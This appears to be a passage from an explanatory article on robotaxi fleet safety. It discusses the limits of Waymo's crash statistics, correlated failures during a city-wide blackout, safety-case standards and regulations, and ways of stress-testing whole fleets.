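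*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026), published when the total mileage was lower, reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges several gaps. It can't adjust for the time of day, and it combines data from all its software versions. Its human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways, where they have driven into closed lanes. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

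There are also too few miles to judge deaths separately. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles and have a 7% chance of having none. Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of the usual 95% standard for showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

These are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages, but they don't plausibly account for all of a reduction this large. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong.

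### One blackout is one trial

The same figures are poor evidence of how a whole fleet behaves in an emergency. A car that stops in a traffic lane without a collision adds nothing to the crash count, so the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout could leave Waymo's record unchanged. Waymo would count a crash if another car hit the stopped one, but not a 40-minute delay to an ambulance stuck behind it.

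Adding stops to the statistics would not be enough, because the cars in one blackout are not independent trials. They all shared the same remote assistants, so the whole day is a single trial of whether a city-wide outage will jam the fleet. Suppose that by 5 PM the fleet had crossed 3,000 dark signals without a serious delay. Those crossings would not support the conclusion that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong, as 3,000 independent trials would.

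The relevant count is therefore the number of city-wide disruptions. With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Disruptions without a jam | Highest chance of a jam next time, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a company operates in ten cities and each has one major disruption a year, it will take 30 years to observe 300 disruptions. Putting more cars in the same cities increases the miles driven but not the number of blackouts. A larger fleet also makes earlier trials, such as Waymo's smaller outages, less relevant, because it can overwhelm the same staff.

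Correlated events also distort the Good–Turing estimate. If one blackout produces 500 requests about dark signals, blackouts look familiar in the log even though the company has been through only one. Suppose engineers instead count each disruption once, and have seen two power cuts, a flood, a fireworks jam, a wildfire and a mobile network failure. Four of the six are of a kind seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next disruption will be of a new kind is about two in three. With only six observations this estimate is rough, but it is much more realistic than one based on the 500 requests.

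### Known, unknown, safe and unsafe

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though no part has broken, because the specification or the sensors were inadequate. It divides all the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car treats a dark signal as a stop sign and cross traffic waits | A driver on the cross street fails to notice that the signal is dark |
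| Unknown | A new type of delivery robot appears and the car happens to give it enough room | A car pulls over after a collision with a person underneath (probably unknown to Cruise until October 2023) |

Engineers shrink the known unsafe area by redesigning the vehicle or restricting where it drives. They shrink the unknown unsafe area by searching for unsafe scenarios, which become known once found. Nobody can list the scenarios that remain unknown, so developers have to use statistics like those above to argue that the leftover risk is acceptable.

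The area a scenario belongs to can also depend on the size of the group. A scenario in which one robotaxi waits half a minute for confirmation at a dark traffic signal is in the known safe area, but one in which eight hundred do so at once may not be. An engineer who classifies scenarios one car at a time will not discover this.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. Because the argument may turn out to be wrong, developers have to state their assumptions and choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that will show when a claim no longer holds. If an indicator crosses its limit, they must correct the vehicle or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

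For example, a company might claim that remote assistants answer nearly every request within a minute. In the invented fleet of 800 cars and ten assistants, an indicator based on waiting time would give no warning until shortly before the jam. The share of time the assistants are busy is a better indicator, because it rises from about two-thirds to almost nine-tenths as the time between each car's requests falls from 60 to 45 minutes.

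A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, also reported tests of two such early indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, this indicator covers only one car and the vehicle ahead, so it could show a safe distance for every car in a fleet that was about to run out of helpers.

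### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules come in two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority in one participating country approves a type of vehicle and the others recognise the approval. Countries write the other text, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law, and it also suits places where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both texts require driving at least as safe as a competent human's, which is a stricter standard than the average driver Waymo compares itself with.

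According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs explained that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring after deployment. This makes sense if the most important scenarios are unknown, because a fixed test can contain only known ones. But it makes the assessor's job harder, because a long and well-organised safety case may still omit an important scenario.

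Officials were still working out the details in October. A British paper proposed considering new requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and doesn't get it, as happened in San Francisco. Another found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new guidance, which will be voluntary and may include chapters on remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders.

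California's 2026 rules make a safety case compulsory. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company's description of its testing "may" include how it covers "unknown unsafe scenarios", a term from ISO 21448. The company may also include the expected size of its fleet. It must describe how it tests its incident response plans, for instance by simulations or dry runs, and how it decides how many remote assistants have to be available at a given time. A good method for deciding this would have to account for the queue for assistance that forms in a blackout.

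The state also collects reports of "vehicle immobilizations", but defines them one vehicle at a time. A car counts only if it is in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives on after remote assistance answers doesn't count. Under this definition, the blackout would have produced at most about 63 immobilizations, because the cars in the other 1,530 or so stops eventually drove away by themselves.

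Responsibility for fleet-wide disruption is also divided. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's rules leave the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements unchanged. When Waymo asked the Commission to approve a larger service area, San Diego's transit agency objected that robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest in August as outside the scope of the review, because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads. The Commission's staff had asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. But the staff's concern was passenger safety, which doesn't address whether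 the cars block buses or trolleys.

### Testing the whole group

A company can stage disruptions instead of waiting 30 years for them. Engineers could connect 800 simulated cars to the real dispatch software and the real remote assistance staff, then simulate an outage of a third of the city's signals. They should increase the load until something fails, because the invented fleet would easily pass a single drill at a low load, and the engineers would miss the threshold at which it jams.

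Tests of message loss need realistic patterns of loss. Suppose cars exchange ten messages a second and 10% get lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing ten given messages in a row is one in ten billion. But a lorry that blocks the signal for one second in every ten also causes a 10% loss, and each time it blocks ten messages in a row. A protocol could pass the first test and fail the second. Tests should also deliver some messages late with a timestamp that looks current, because some safety proofs assume that this never happens.

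Mixed fleets are harder to test fully. If six companies' cars use a four-way junction, there are 126 possible mixes of four cars, even ignoring which car is on which arm. When one company updates its software, the 56 mixes that include its cars need retesting. Companies would also have to give one another, or a neutral laboratory, access to software they normally keep secret.

Research provides good evidence that group tests find problems that single-car tests miss. *CoSafe* found in simulations that separate safety monitors almost tripled the number of deadlocks, which a test with only one monitored car could not have shown. In the eight-car cruise control test, braking grew stronger down the line until the last car handed control to its driver, but that model was already on sale. There is much less public evidence that robotaxi companies have found fleet-wide faults this way before deployment.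 Waymo, for example, made its two main fixes for dark signals after the blackout.

Other industries go further and deliberately cause failures in systems that are in use. In the early 2010s, Netflix began randomly switching off its own servers during working hours, so that its engineers could find hidden dependencies while they were at work. A robotaxi company can't safely do this with cars in traffic, but it could disconnect parked cars or flood its helpers with simulated requests on a quiet morning.

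Staged disruptions still aren't a random sample of future ones, because engineers choose them. Engineers can partly make up for this by testing the loss of shared resources rather than every possible cause. A mobile network may fail because of a fire, a software bug or a severed cable, but in each case the cars lose their connection. If a fleet depends on six shared resources, such as the network, the map, the traffic signals, the depots, the helpers and the dispatch software, there are six ways to lose one and 15 ways to lose two. Those 21 drills would include the combination from December 2025, when the power cut knocked out the signals and affected Waymo's own buildings.
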